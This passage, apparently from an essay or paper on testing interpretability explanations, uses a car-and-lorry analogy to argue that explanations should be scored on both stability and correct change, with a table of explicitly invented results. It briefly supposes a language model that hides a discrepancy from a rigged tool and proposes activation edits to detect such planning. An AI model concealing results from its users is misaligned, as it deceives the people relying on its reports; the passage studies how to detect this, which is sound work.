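If the car stays stopped after the lorry disappears, a red light may have been holding it there. In that case, the explanation citing the lorry was wrong or incomplete at every step, and stayed the same only because the lorry was always in view. But a driver can have two sufficient reasons to wait. Removing the lorry and the red light separately, and then together, would show whether the lorry was irrelevant or one of two causes.

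The protocol also applies to language models. For the rigged tool, one could rerun the same conversation with a tool that correctly returns 491. If the explanation at the answer still mentioned deception, the discrepancy could not have been the cause. One could also edit the activations at the tokens just before the answer to test whether the model was already planning to hide the result.

Invented results for three explanation methods show why stability should not be the only score:

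| Explanation | Correctly stays the same | Correctly changes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Heavily smoothed | 98% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Unsmoothed | 85% | 80% | 0.82 |

Ranking these methods by stability alone would reverse their order. The two percentages should still appear beside the combined score, because a user who needs warning of sudden changes may accept more false alarms than one who reviews a finished episode.

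No set of edits can settle the question completely. Mohammad and colleagues prove that a detector that uses only a model's responses cannot distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically to every intervention tried. For example, two cars may react the same way to every change in the gap, even though one measures the distance and the other uses the apparent size of the car ahead. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to put a larger vehicle at the same distance.
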